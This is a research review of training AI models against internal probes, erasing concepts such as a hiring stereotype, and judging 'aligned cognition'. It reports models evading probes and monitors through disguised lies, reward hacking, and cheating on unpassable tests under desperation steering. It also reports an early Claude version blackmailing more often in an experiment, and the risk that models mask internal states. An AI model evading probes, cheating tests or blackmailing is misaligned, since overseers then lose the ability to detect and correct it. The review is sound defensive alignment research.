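A KL penalty preserved the model's answers to ordinary instructions. With a fixed probe, the activations soon crossed its boundary, but the answers remained very harmful. Updating the probe after each step, using the model's current activations on the same labelled texts, made harmful answers much less common. The selected models kept at least 95% of their general ability. The method also made Qwen3-14B more honest on a test of whether it contradicts its own beliefs under pressure.

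After training, newly fitted probes could separate harmful from harmless text about as well as before. The models' behaviour did change, but they rarely refused dangerous requests and often treated them as innocent ones. When asked how to make a bomb, one model gave a recipe for a "bomb" chicken dish. The penalty had discouraged harmful content without specifying what the model should do instead.

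Fel and colleagues found a similar difference between old and new probes when they trained against reward hacking. Letting the gradient pass through the score badly damaged the original probe, even in runs where the cheating stopped, but a refitted linear probe worked again. The original probe's failure was therefore no evidence that the model was still cheating, and a developer who relied on that probe would have lost the ability to check.

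### Fixed or updated probes

The Zurich and Tübingen results seem to favour updating the probe, but Fel and colleagues report better results with a frozen one. In the same harmlessness setting, they used a fixed direction on a frozen copy of the original model as a reward. The resulting models were less harmful than equally useful models trained with the continuously updated probes they tested, and probes were more reliable on them after training.

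The two findings are compatible because the studies froze different things. The first fixed the probe but let the model it read keep changing, and the gradient could move the activations directly across the probe's boundary. The second fixed both the probe and the model it read, and no gradient passed through either.

| Model the probe reads | Probe's weights | Gradient through the probe | Results so far |
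|---|---|---|---|
| Model in training | Fixed | Yes | Little improvement in behaviour, and damage to the original probe |
| Model in training | Updated | Yes | Better behaviour, and new probes still worked |
| Model in training | Fixed | No | Honesty or evasion, depending on the penalties and the probe |
| Original model | Fixed | No | Better behaviour with a good probe, disguised lies with a weak one |

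The reward hacking experiments are an exception to the first row, because behaviour did improve in them. The rows also come from different tasks and models, so they cannot show that the method alone caused each difference.

A probe needs some updating just to stay accurate while a model is changing. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that probes fell to near-chance performance within 1,500 steps of further training. In all nine cases tested, the researchers restored them with an affine map, which multiplies the activations by a matrix and adds a constant. They fitted the map without labels by comparing old and new activations on the same texts. The information in those cases had only moved. Another kind of training in the same study destroyed information, and new probes failed too.

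Nanda worried that updating might leave a model that no probe can read. This has not happened in the language models tested so far, where newly fitted linear probes usually recovered the concept. But Fel and colleagues describe how a concept can lose its linear form and survive in a pattern that only a non-linear probe detects.

Refitting the probe may also matter less when no gradient passes through it. Taufeeque and colleagues periodically refitted their probes during training and found that this had little effect on how often the models became honest. This makes sense if the models were evading the probe mainly through their wording, since the refitted probe may misjudge the same wording.

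### Conditions for using a probe in training

Cundy and Gleave recommend training with a lie detector only if it catches more than 90% of lies in the relevant setting. They also advise developers to limit the model's exploration, keep it close to a trusted honest model, and hold back other detectors to check for evasion. The later experiments suggest that the model also needs an honest way to earn its reward that is reasonably easy to learn, and that developers should avoid backpropagating through the probe where they can.

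The advice to hold back other detectors is harder to follow than it looks. Wong and colleagues also trained models against a language-model judge, whose accuracy fell by 43% in the first three runs. The accuracy of three other judges, which were not used in training, fell by 30% to 34%. Text that fooled one judge tended to fool them all, so the held-out judges gave much less independent evidence than three unrelated judges would have. The engineers would do better to hold out a different kind of evidence, such as long prompts and side-by-side comparisons of candidates.

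Several of these safeguards do not work for a silent association. The KL penalty discourages disguised cheating because the disguise takes unusual wording, but a model can hide an association in its activations without changing its wording. If the assistant already gives equal recommendations, a version that has lost the association and a version that has hidden it could write the same text. Both would then receive the same KL penalty and task reward, so only the probe would distinguish them, and the engineers would be training against it.

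A frozen copy of the original assistant would not help either, because its activation at a candidate's name never changes, so the penalty would stay constant. The remaining option is to update the probe and pass the gradient through it. So far, researchers have judged this method by whether models gave fewer harmful or dishonest answers, evidence that the hiring company would not have.

Fel and colleagues offer one alternative, which is to penalise a model's reliance on a concept and let it keep the representation. One of their own examples is a résumé screener that may represent an applicant's gender but should not base its decision on it. In a simplified version, the assistant's rating is u · h, where u is a list of weights, and the penalty is

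reliance penalty = (u · w)²

With the competence direction w = (0.6, 0.8), a rating that used u = (1, 0) would depend on that direction and incur a penalty of 0.36. A rating that used u = (0.8, −0.6) would incur none. Fel and colleagues used a similar penalty on models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. It reduced sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users to please them, without changes to the training data, and a refitted linear probe could still read the concept afterwards. If the hiring assistant does not use the association, the penalty is already near zero and training will leave the association in place. But the engineers can measure reliance only on the prompts they have, which is also the main weakness of their output tests.

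The reported successes also mean something different in the hiring case. When a new toxicity probe works after training, developers can still monitor toxic replies, which is what they want. The engineers would want a new competence probe to distinguish descriptions of good and bad work, but to give a résumé the same score under names from either group. If the probe still scored group A's names higher for low competence, the training would have failed. If it could no longer recognise bad work either, the training would have damaged the assistant's ability to assess anyone. The experiments with probes for lying, toxicity and harm test something like whether the probe can still distinguish good work from bad, but not whether it treats the two groups' names alike.

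Most of these experiments also penalised a trait that showed up in the model's behaviour, and used models with no more than 32 billion parameters. Cundy and Gleave are unsure how the results would differ in larger models. Lie detectors tend to be more accurate on larger models, but a larger model may also need fewer examples of undetected lies to learn from them.

Researchers could test whether training against a probe removes a silent association by planting one that affects recommendations only when a rare phrase appears in the prompt. One team would train against a probe without ever using the phrase, trying both fixed and updated probes. Another team, which knew the phrase, would then use it to check whether the bias remained. If the bias remained but a new competence probe no longer detected the association, the training would have hidden the problem. If the bias was gone, researchers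 would have their first direct evidence that training against a probe can remove an association that ordinary outputs do not reveal.

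## Whether editing removes an association or only its readable trace

Instead of training against the probe, the hiring company's engineers could edit the association out. An edit gives the assistant no reward for evading a detector, but the engineers would still use the probe to choose what to delete. If the probe captures only part of the association, an edit can delete everything the probe detects and leave the rest working. Researchers first found this problem in the word embeddings of older language systems.

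### Deleting one direction

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, worked out a gender direction from pairs such as "he" and "she". With every word's list scaled to length 1, they measured the bias of a word w as

bias of w = w · (he − she)

They then set the gender component to zero for every word that should be neutral, such as "nurse", and adjusted dozens of gendered pairs so that each neutral word was equally distant from both words in a pair. The bias was gone by their measure, and the embeddings did as well as before on standard tests of word similarity.

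Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, looked for remaining bias by having an algorithm sort the 1,000 words most biased before the edit into two clusters, without telling it anything about gender. The clusters matched the words' original bias 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% in the unedited embeddings. A non-linear classifier trained on 1,000 biased words identified the original bias of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy, down from 98.3% before the edit.

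The bias survived because deleting one direction hardly changes the distances between most words. After the edit, "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg warned that a résumé classifier could learn to favour men from clues like these, even without access to the gender direction.

The same could happen in the hiring assistant. Suppose that one number in its activation for a résumé records the candidate's group, and the engineers set that number to zero. Three other numbers record whether the candidate went to a certain college, lived in a certain district and belonged to a certain club. Each is 1 for 80% of group A's candidates and 20% of group B's, and 0 for the rest. Within each group, the three features are independent. A new probe can add the three numbers and guess group A if the total is at least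 2. Its accuracy is

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

The engineers have completely deleted the direction they found, but a linear probe can still identify a candidate's group 90% of the time. With five such features, it would be right 94% of the time. The engineers can't simply delete the other numbers too, because a candidate's college may be relevant to the job.

### Deleting every linear trace

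Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, proposed to keep deleting until linear classifiers find nothing more. Their method, iterative projection, repeats three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the activations.
2. Delete the component of each activation that the classifier uses.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and stop when it does no better than always guessing the most common class.

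After 35 rounds of deleting directions learned from data, a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender bias from word embeddings had fallen from 100% to 49.3%. Learning the directions worked better than having people choose them. Ten rounds reduced accuracy to 54.4%, while deleting ten hand-chosen directions left it at 80.7%. But a small neural network could still recover the gender from the fully edited embeddings 85.0% of the time.

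Each round also risks deleting useful information. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one well-chosen projection protected about as well as the 35 rounds and changed the embeddings less.

Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, explain why one projection can be enough. They prove that no linear probe can predict an attribute better than a constant guess if and only if every group has the same average activation. If the averages are equal, a linear probe gives every group the same average score, because that score depends only on the group's average activation. With the usual (convex) losses, the average loss over a group is never lower than the loss at its average score, so the probe cannot beat one that gives every example that same score.

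LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible. For two groups the edit is

edited h = h − a × d, where a = dᵀΣ⁻¹(h − m) ÷ dᵀΣ⁻¹d

Here d is group A's average activation minus group B's, m is the overall average, and Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how the activation's numbers vary together. On average, a is exactly 1 higher for group A than for group B, so subtracting a × d from each activation makes the two groups' averages equal.

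LEACE's guarantee covers only linear probes on the data the engineers used to fit the edit. Suppose that group A's activations are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), equally often, and group B's are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so LEACE would change nothing, and a linear probe fitted in the usual way would give every candidate the same score. But the product of the two numbers is always 1 for group A and −1 for group B. A language model's multilayer perceptrons can approximate such products, so a later layer could make the group linearly readable. Attention could also bring the information back from tokens the engineers had not edited.

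Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE at every layer in turn to deal with later layers, fitting each edit after making the previous one. When they removed part-of-speech information from LLaMA 7B, its loss on ordinary text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Deleting random directions left the loss at 0.69, so the model had relied heavily on part-of-speech information. They wanted further tests on much narrower concepts and doubted that any edit could defeat every non-linear detector without damaging the activations.

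### Equal averages and unequal treatment

Even linear systems can become biased again after LEACE. Belrose and colleagues used a classifier to predict people's professions from embeddings of their biographies. Its accuracy differed between men and women by 0.198 on average, and applying LEACE to the embeddings reduced this gap to 0.084. When they refitted the classifier on the edited embeddings, the gap rose to 0.158, undoing about two thirds of the improvement.

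One possible reason is that groups can have equal averages overall but not within a profession. Ravfogel and colleagues had noticed that an edit might hide gender across a whole dataset while leaving it readable among nurses. In the hiring assistant, suppose that an activation has two numbers: g, which is 1 for group A and 0 for group B, and q, which is 1 if the candidate has an engineering degree. A quarter of group A's candidates have the degree and three quarters of group B's do. The average activations are (1, 0.25) and (0, 0.75). LEACE deletes the difference between them, and the only information left is the value of q + 0.5g:

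| Group | With the degree | Without the degree | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |

The averages are equal, as the theorem requires. But among candidates with the same qualification, this number still identifies the group every time, and a rating based on it would now favour group A.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that this conflict is general. If an attribute is associated with the task label, any edit that makes the attribute linearly unreadable both overall and within each label also removes all linear information about the task. In the paper's tests on chest X-ray embeddings, LEACE left the presence of a chest tube detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. The paper's own variant, which equalises the averages within each diagnosis, recovered most of the accuracy lost with LEACE.

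The hiring company could use the variant to equalise the groups' averages among equally qualified candidates, but it would need a fair measure of qualification. If the engineers used recruiters' past decisions as that measure, they would build the recruiters' prejudice into the edit.

An edit may be good enough without removing all the information. Karvonen and Marks's midpoint edit nearly closed the hiring gap on realistic prompts, which is what matters to applicants. An edit can also appear to work when it has mostly failed. *Centered Ablation* (2026) deleted emotion directions from three models while they wrote stories. The emotion's vocabulary became 17% less frequent on average, but the share of stories that a judge found to express the emotion fell by only 2.9 percentage points.

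### Blocking a concept during fine-tuning

Two methods from 2025 are designed to keep a model from learning something unwanted during fine-tuning. Researchers have tested them mostly on emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, can make a model misbehave broadly.

Helena Casademunt and colleagues, who include Nanda, Karvonen and Marks, developed concept ablation fine-tuning. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, describe the procedure:

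1. Fine-tune a copy of the model normally and record how its activations differ from the original's.
2. Break the differences down into a few main directions. (A sparse autoencoder can supply the directions instead.)
3. Have a person or another model read the passages that most strongly activate each direction, and select the directions that represent the unwanted concept.
4. Fine-tune the original model while deleting those directions from its activations at several layers.
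5. Stop deleting them when training ends.

The deletion in step 4 is

h ← h − QQᵀh

where the columns of Q are the selected directions. It applies to the gradient as well, so training cannot reduce the loss by using those directions at those layers. According to *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), the method reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in one 32-billion-parameter model and about sixfold in Mistral Small 24B.

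Preventative steering does the reverse and adds the unwanted trait during training. It uses a persona vector, e, which is the model's average activation when a prompt tells it to show a trait, such as being evil, minus its average when a prompt tells it to be helpful. At one layer, developers replace each activation with

h + αe

where α sets the strength, and they stop when training ends. Suppose that the training data are easiest to predict with an activation 3 units along the evil direction. If developers add s units and the weights learn to supply v, the loss might be

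loss = (3 − s − v)²

Suppose fitting the training data takes 3 units of a trait. If steering supplies s units during training, the model learns the remaining v = 3 − s, and only v remains afterwards. With no steering, the model learns 3 units. If developers supply all 3, it learns none. If they steer 2 units away from the trait, it learns 5 to compensate. This last case may explain an experiment cited in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), in which steering a model away from a bad persona during training raised its misalignment rate from 24% to 51%.

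*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) tested preventative steering on a seven-billion-parameter model trained on four sets of subtly harmful answers. The steering reduced emergent misalignment by 96.6% on average. After training on bad medical advice, for example, 0.2% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned, compared with 19.8% without steering.

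The side effects of steering depended on the kind of training. Steering did not impair supervised training on harmless tasks, and the model even answered more questions correctly in Faroese. But it also weakened the narrow behaviour being trained, cutting the share of harmful medical answers from 52% to 30%. That reduction would be welcome in a real product, but it shows that steering blocks more than the spread of the trait. Steering did far more harm in reinforcement learning. Ordinary training raised a smaller model's accuracy on maths problems from 66% to 91%, but accuracy stayed at 66% with weak steering and fell to 38% with strong steering.

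Kaczér and colleagues got nearly the same protection, a 94.3% reduction, by mixing in 5% of carefully chosen ordinary examples. This did not interfere with learning the narrow task, but it produced more incoherent answers than steering did.

Riché and colleagues compared methods on nine tasks where a model had to learn one trait without learning another. On average, preventative steering balanced these two goals better than concept ablation, but results varied widely between tasks. They used a modified version of concept ablation that finds its directions differently, so the comparison may not reflect how well the original method performs.

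### Preventing and removing

Nadaf's experiments show how much the timing of an intervention can matter. He identified a small set of persona directions in Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful training, by having the model read identical answers attributed to a reckless speaker and to a cautious one. Deleting these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, whereas deleting random directions left it at 27.5%. But when Nadaf fine-tuned the model normally and deleted the persona directions only as it wrote its answers, 36% of the misalignment disappeared.

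Permanent edits to the weights after training did no better. One edit subtracted the persona component from fine-tuning's changes to the weights. This component was only 0.3% of the total change, and removing it did not reduce the misalignment. Another edit stopped certain weights from writing to the persona directions. When Nadaf then added the persona to the activations at increasing strength, misaligned answers became more likely at the same strength as in the unedited model. When he searched for the persona directions again, about 97% of what he found lay in the space those weights could no longer write to.

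A block during training only has to make the unwanted solution harder to learn than another one, whereas an edit after training has to reach every place where the model stores or uses what it learned. An association from pretraining may be spread over many layers and correlated features, as gender was in word embeddings, and useful abilities may depend on the same weights. Even prevention had a side effect in Nadaf's experiment, since the model no longer learned to give the narrow bad advice either. He points out that his measure of whether the model learned this advice overlaps with his measure of misalignment, so the result is not independent evidence of lost ability. All of his results come from one model.

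The hiring assistant's association probably formed in pretraining. If the engineers fine-tune the assistant on recruiters' decisions, either 2025 method might stop those decisions from strengthening the association, but neither would remove it.

### Erased concepts that return

Companies often keep training a model after editing it, which can undo the edit. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) examined this in small networks that had learned logical clauses. After the researchers erased one clause, training on unrelated clauses could bring it back, mostly by reversing the weight changes that had erased it. The clauses shared features, so restoring a feature for one helped restore it for others. In the hiring assistant, ordinary training on text about colleges and districts might likewise restore features that the engineers had weakened.

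If an association returns quickly during retraining, that suggests the edit suppressed it without removing it, but researchers have to rule out that the retraining taught it again. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) does this by retraining edited models on paragraphs about an erased topic that do not contain the answers to the test questions. If the model can answer the questions again, it must have kept some of the knowledge. With two existing erasure methods, accuracy reached its highest recovered level within two passes through the paragraphs.

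Another control is a model that never learned the concept. *Lost but not erased* (2026) trained speech models on German, then switched them to French. These models later relearned German faster than models with no earlier exposure learned it, but they lost this advantage when the researchers replaced their earliest layers. German had left traces in those layers that performance in French would not reveal.

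Training can eventually remove what remains of an association after the behaviour stops. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), networks learned an artificial grammar and then trained on text that omitted some of its rules. They soon stopped using those rules but could still relearn most of them much faster than a new network could. That advantage disappeared only after much more training. A developer who ended training when the networks stopped using the rules would have left most of the knowledge in place.

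Some edits resist retraining better than others. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) tested six ways of removing Van Gogh's style from an image generator, then retrained each edited model for 100 steps on images in that style. With five of the methods, the style reappeared in more than 80% of test images. With the sixth, it appeared in 27.5%, up from 8% before retraining.

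### Telling removal from concealment

If the engineers edit the assistant, they can run several tests on a copy of it. Each could expose concealment that the others miss.

| Test | If the edit removed the association | If the edit concealed it |
|---|---|---|
| Fit new competence probes, linear and non-linear, at later layers and among equally qualified candidates | The same résumé scores equally under either group's names | At least one probe gives group A's names a worse score |
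| Amplify the signal for group A and measure the competence score | The score hardly moves | The score worsens about as much as before the edit |
| Retrain briefly on prejudiced text about group A that never mentions work | Bias in hiring returns slowly, if at all | Bias in hiring returns quickly |
| Try prompts that brought out bias before the edit, if there were any | The ratings stay equal | The bias reappears on some of them |

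In the second test, which adapts Nadaf's, the engineers should amplify the signal for group A to learn whether the group's names still lead to the low-competence signal. Nadaf amplified the unwanted persona itself, but amplifying the low-competence signal ought to lower the ratings even after a perfect edit, because the assistant still has to mark down weak candidates.

For the retraining test, the engineers have no assistant that never encountered the stereotype. They could instead invent a group, with names that do not appear in the pretraining data, and give the assistant the same prejudiced text about it. A measure of what the edit left behind would be

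savings = 1 − (examples needed for group A ÷ examples needed for the invented group)

If hiring bias appeared after 50 examples about group A but only after 500 about an invented group, the bias about group A would have taken 90% fewer examples to learn. That is a savings of 0.9, and it would mean the edit had left most of the association in place. The test would need several invented groups, because the assistant might learn more slowly about unfamiliar names for reasons unrelated to the association.

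The fourth test should include prompts that resemble the fine-tuning material. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that common remedies for emergent misalignment can leave it hidden until a prompt contains the right cue. The paper did not study preventative steering, but one of Nadaf's edited models also became more inclined to give misaligned answers when he gave it such a cue.

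The engineers should also check whether an edit makes the assistant worse at finding prejudice in recruiters' notes. Nadaf measured a related ability, portraying a bad character on request. He stopped fine-tuning from changing the weights most involved in the persona, which modestly reduced the model's preference for misaligned answers. The model's score for portraying a capable bad author fell from 9.31 to 3.50, while the same restriction on random weights left it at 9.56. Recognising a prejudiced remark is a different task from writing as a prejudiced person, so an edit might impair it less.

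Complete removal would probably have greater drawbacks, though, because the assistant would have to relearn the stereotype about group A as slowly as it would learn one about a group that does not exist. If the company wants the assistant to catch prejudice, the engineers should aim to stop the stereotype from affecting ratings, and accept that some tests will still find it.

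## What "aligned cognition" should mean

An assistant that treats applicants fairly but still carries a stereotype could be a success or an unfinished repair, depending on what its developers want alignment to cover. They could judge its cognition, the processing between its input and its output, by any of four standards:

- Tested outputs: the model gives good answers on the inputs its developers have tried.
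- Robust outputs: it gives good answers on any input, even when something disturbs its activations.
- Acceptable causes: it reaches its answers for acceptable reasons.
- Clean activations: nothing undesirable appears anywhere in its activations.

Tested outputs are the easiest to check. If the engineers submit 3,000 matched pairs of résumés and find no unequal treatment, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.1%, but only for résumés like the ones they submitted.

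To check that outputs are robust, the engineers have to search for the worst input and the worst disturbance, and if they find no failure, they may just have searched badly. They also have to limit the size of the disturbances. To screen out weak candidates, an assistant must lower its rating when its low-competence signal is strong, so artificially strengthening that signal enough will make any useful assistant reject a good candidate.

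Fairly small pushes can change behavior too. In an experiment in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, researchers gave Claude seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. They steered it along a direction for desperation, using pushes up to a tenth as long as a typical activation. Claude cheated about 5% of the time when they pushed it away from desperation and about 70% when they pushed it towards desperation. The same direction also became more active in a transcript without steering as Claude kept failing the tests, so steering is not the only thing that can activate it.

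To check for acceptable causes, the engineers have to trace how a candidate's name could affect the rating and intervene on each path. They also have to decide which considerations are acceptable, which they can't do by experiment. To check for clean activations, they need a list of forbidden concepts and a detector for each. They also need some reason to believe that a better detector would find nothing more, and nobody knows how to provide one.

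### Where the verdicts differ

Let q be the rating that a candidate's qualifications deserve, and let s be the strength of the low-competence signal that the candidate's name triggers. Normally s is 1 for group A and 0 for group B. The table compares four assistants the company might have. Each keeps its rating the same when the engineers change only the name on a résumé, so all four pass on tested outputs.

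| How the assistant rates a candidate | Robust outputs | Acceptable causes | Clean activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives q and ignores s | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Gives q − s, then adds a fixed 1 for group A | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Gives q − s, then adds back exactly s | Pass | Disputed | Fail |
| Gives q plus credit for certain colleges, with no trace of s | Pass | Depends on whether the college matters for the job | Pass |

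The assistant with the fixed correction fails on robust outputs because a prompt that doubled s would lower the ratings of group A's candidates by a point. The assistant that adds back exactly s gives a rating of q on every input, so no output test could distinguish it from the assistant that ignores s. Someone who judges strictly by causes would still object that a prejudice enters the calculation, while someone who looks at the net effect of a name would find nothing wrong.

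The assistant that gives credit for certain colleges has the cleanest activations but may be the least fair. If few people from group A attended those colleges, the assistant will reject more applicants from that group, and the engineers would not detect this by changing applicants' names. Clean activations are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for fair treatment.

Unpleasant content can also contribute to good behaviour. One user asked Claude how to maximise engagement among young, low-income players who already spent heavily on a mobile game's chance-based features. A direction for anger was active as Claude reasoned about the harm, and Claude refused. That is only a correlation, but Anthropic's summary of *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* reports that when researchers reduced the "nervous" direction in an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model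 attempted blackmail more often.

A model may need to represent a concept to avoid expressing it. Dehaene and colleagues describe an experiment in which Claude read a passage about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. Anthropic's researchers asked it to name either the country or a different one, then deleted the direction for "France" in the earlier J-space layers. Claude could still name France about as well as before, but it failed about five times as often when asked for a different country. An assistant that has to disregard a candidate's ethnicity may likewise need to represent it.

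Someone who wanted clean activations could reply that the list of forbidden content should be narrower. It might allow the assistant to represent a stereotype as something other people believe but forbid it to rely on one. To apply that rule, the engineers would have to judge the content by its effects rather than its presence.

### Continence and virtue

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguishes the continent person, who has strong bad desires and resists them, from the temperate person, who does not have them. He counts only the temperate person as virtuous, though both act well. The assistant that marks group A down and then compensates resembles the continent person, as does the version of Claude that Anthropic trained on reflections, which gave misleading summaries again once researchers removed its representations of ethics.

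Aristotle's ranking makes practical sense for the hiring company, because a continent assistant is fair only while its correction works. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic is more accepting of continence. It predicts that parts of Claude's conduct and cognition will not fit the character the document describes, and hopes Claude will still treat safety and ethics as "ideals to strive for".

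The comparison fails in two ways. An assistant that ignores s has no temptation to resist, because an unused association doesn't pull it towards any act the way a bad desire pulls a person towards a bad one. It is closer to a temperate person who knows what other people crave. Continent people also resist because they judge the act to be wrong, whereas a fixed correction of one point may be just a number that happened to lower the training loss, and it would stay the same if the prejudice doubled.

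The two cases also differ in how they develop. Aristotle thought people become just by doing just acts, so someone who keeps resisting a desire may eventually lose it. Training on outputs has no similar tendency to improve the assistant's internal associations once its recommendations are equal.

### Associations that people reject

Psychologists measure some unwanted associations with the implicit association test, which times participants as they sort words and faces by pressing keys. For example, it compares their speed when Black faces share a key with pleasant words to their speed when Black faces share a key with unpleasant words. Many people who sincerely reject racism are faster with the prejudiced pairing.

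Philosophers disagree about whether people are responsible for such associations. Angela Smith argues in *Responsibility for Attitudes* (2005) that people are answerable for attitudes that reflect their judgements about what matters, even if they never chose them. Neil Levy argues in *Consciousness, Implicit Attitudes and Moral Responsibility* (2014) that people are often not directly responsible for acts that implicit attitudes cause, because they are not conscious of what makes the acts wrong.

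Whether weakening the associations would improve behaviour is a separate question from blame. *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) examined it by combining 492 studies with 87,418 participants. The procedures changed implicit measures, though often by less than 0.3 standard deviations. They generally produced only trivial changes in behaviour, which the changes in implicit measures did not explain.

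This should make engineers cautious about treating a lower probe score as an achievement in itself. But the evidence transfers only partly. Most of the studies used a single short session, whereas training permanently changes a model's weights. Implicit tests also infer associations from reaction times, and a person's score can vary noticeably from day to day, which makes any link with behaviour harder to detect. In a model, by contrast, engineers can read the same activation repeatedly and edit it directly. When Karvonen and Marks edited the race and gender directions in real models, the gap in hiring rates nearly disappeared, so some internal changes do affect decisions.

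Blame transfers even less well. A person with an unwanted association has to live with it, and it may seem harsh to blame them for something they absorbed as a child. But the hiring company chose the assistant and can replace it. If the association harms an applicant, the company has to answer for it, whether or not the assistant "really" holds the prejudice.

### Telling a model not to think about something

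The company might try telling the assistant not to think about ethnicity. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* suggests that this could bring ethnicity to mind, much as people have trouble not thinking of a white bear when told not to. Researchers asked Claude to copy an unrelated sentence while ignoring some concept, and used the J-lens to see whether the concept appeared. It appeared much less often than when they asked Claude to think about it, but more often than when they never mentioned it, when the rate was close to zero. Wording such as "Don't think about X" worked less well than telling Claude to ignore X.

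The researchers then gave Claude and its base model, the version from before assistant training, a stricter instruction about 40 concepts (30 famous names, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and ten common nouns). Both models copied the sentence perfectly every time. In both, the forbidden concept reached the J-lens's top five words at some point in nearly every trial.

In Claude, words beginning with "fail" also reached the top five in 93% of the trials in which it was supposed to suppress a concept, and "damn" did so in 82%. In the base model, the rates were 17% and 30%. None of these words appeared in either model when the model was told to think about the concept.

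The researchers tentatively interpret the words as a sign that Claude monitors its own thinking. The instruction alone might suggest failing, so they have not shown that the failure causes the words. Trials in which suppression succeeded could help settle this, but there were hardly any.

The four standards give very different results for this experiment. Claude passes on tested outputs because the copied sentences were perfect. The forbidden concept had no visible effect on those sentences, so it gives no visible grounds for objection under the causal standard. Claude fails almost completely on clean activations. It also failed at part of its task, because the instruction covered its thinking as well as its writing. The result gives the hiring company a reason not to rely on an instruction to remove an association. The researchers changed only the prompt, so the experiment does not show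 what training would do.

### Anthropic's statements on masking

Developers who judge a model only by its outputs may teach it to hide what they object to. Anthropic addresses this risk for emotions in its 2026 constitution for Claude. To the extent that Claude has something like emotions, Anthropic wants "to avoid Claude masking or suppressing internal states it might have", including negative states and states that seem to conflict with the character the constitution describes. The constitution also asks Claude to use discretion about sharing emotions, which in professional settings might mean keeping minor reactions to itself unless someone asks.

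*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* warns that training models to suppress emotional expression may leave the emotional representations in place and teach models to "simply conceal their inner processes". This habit could then spread to other kinds of secrecy or dishonesty. In its summary of the research, Anthropic similarly warns that such training could teach models to "mask their internal representations", which it calls a form of learned deception. The researchers did not train a model this way, so their experiments do not test this prediction.

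Neither document says that Anthropic will leave Claude's internal states unchanged. The summary suggests that developers might make models less likely to associate failing tests with desperation, or strengthen their representations of calm. Anthropic objects to a mismatch between what a model represents internally and what it reveals, and training could remove that mismatch by changing either one.

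The documents do not discuss prejudice, but the distinction between discretion and masking is useful for thinking about the hiring assistant. An assistant that leaves a stereotype out of its recommendation is being discreet. It would be masking if an auditor asked whether it associated group A with low competence and it denied an association it could have reported. Training that penalised every mention of the stereotype could produce that denial, and could also make the assistant less likely to tell the company about prejudice in recruiters' notes.

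### The case for judging causes

The best reason to judge the causes of a model's behaviour is that they determine what it will do in untested cases. The constitution makes this argument about values. Anthropic wants Claude to avoid unethical acts because Claude has internalised good values, and it expects values "merely imposed on us by others" to be brittle and thinks they might crack under pressure.

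Causes can also reveal unfairness that a group average conceals. Suppose that two candidates from group A both deserve a rating of 7. One has a name that triggers only a weak low-competence signal, with s = 0.2, and the other has a name that triggers a strong one, with s = 1.8. An assistant that subtracts s and adds a fixed 1 gives them these ratings:

- weak signal: 7 − 0.2 + 1 = 7.8
- strong signal: 7 − 1.8 + 1 = 6.2

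If the two kinds of name are equally common, group A's average is 7, the same as the average for equally qualified candidates from group B, so the engineers' comparison of groups would show no bias. But with a cutoff of 7, the company would interview group A candidates with one kind of name and reject equally qualified ones with the other. The engineers could have found this from outputs alone by comparing individual names, but they would have had little reason to look unless they knew how the correction worked.

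Outputs can also look harmless because they don't show what caused them. When researchers steered Claude towards desperation in the programming experiment, it cheated more, yet in some cases its reasoning was calm and methodical. In those cases, a reader could still detect the cheating in the code, but could not learn its cause from the reasoning. Similarly, a company cannot honestly tell a rejected applicant why they were rejected unless it knows the cause.

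### The case for judging behaviour alone

The assistant's recommendations can help or harm applicants, and its internal processes affect them only through its behaviour. Applicants, regulators and rival experts can also check that behaviour without access to the model's weights. If a company claimed that its assistant had acceptable reasons, everyone else would have to trust the company's tools for inspecting the model.

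Those instruments are not yet reliable enough to justify that trust. In Anthropic's blackmail experiment, Claude usually declined to blackmail even after researchers deleted its representations of being tested. It seems to have declined both because it suspected a test and because it objected on ethical grounds, and in most runs either reason might have been enough. If so, deleting one reason would not change the outcome, and an experimenter could wrongly conclude that it had played no part. The same mistake could happen if the hiring assistant had two prejudiced reasons for rejecting a candidate, either of which was enough.

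Reading the reasons directly is no easier. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* acknowledges that researchers cannot predict whether an arbitrary computation will use the J-space, and it does not claim that monitoring the J-space is enough. Asking the assistant for its reasons would not settle the matter either, since models, like people, can give false accounts of their reasoning.

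Requiring acceptable causes could also make the evidence for them less reliable. If a regulator certified assistants by their scores on a particular probe, companies would have a reason to train against that probe, and the scores would soon become less informative.

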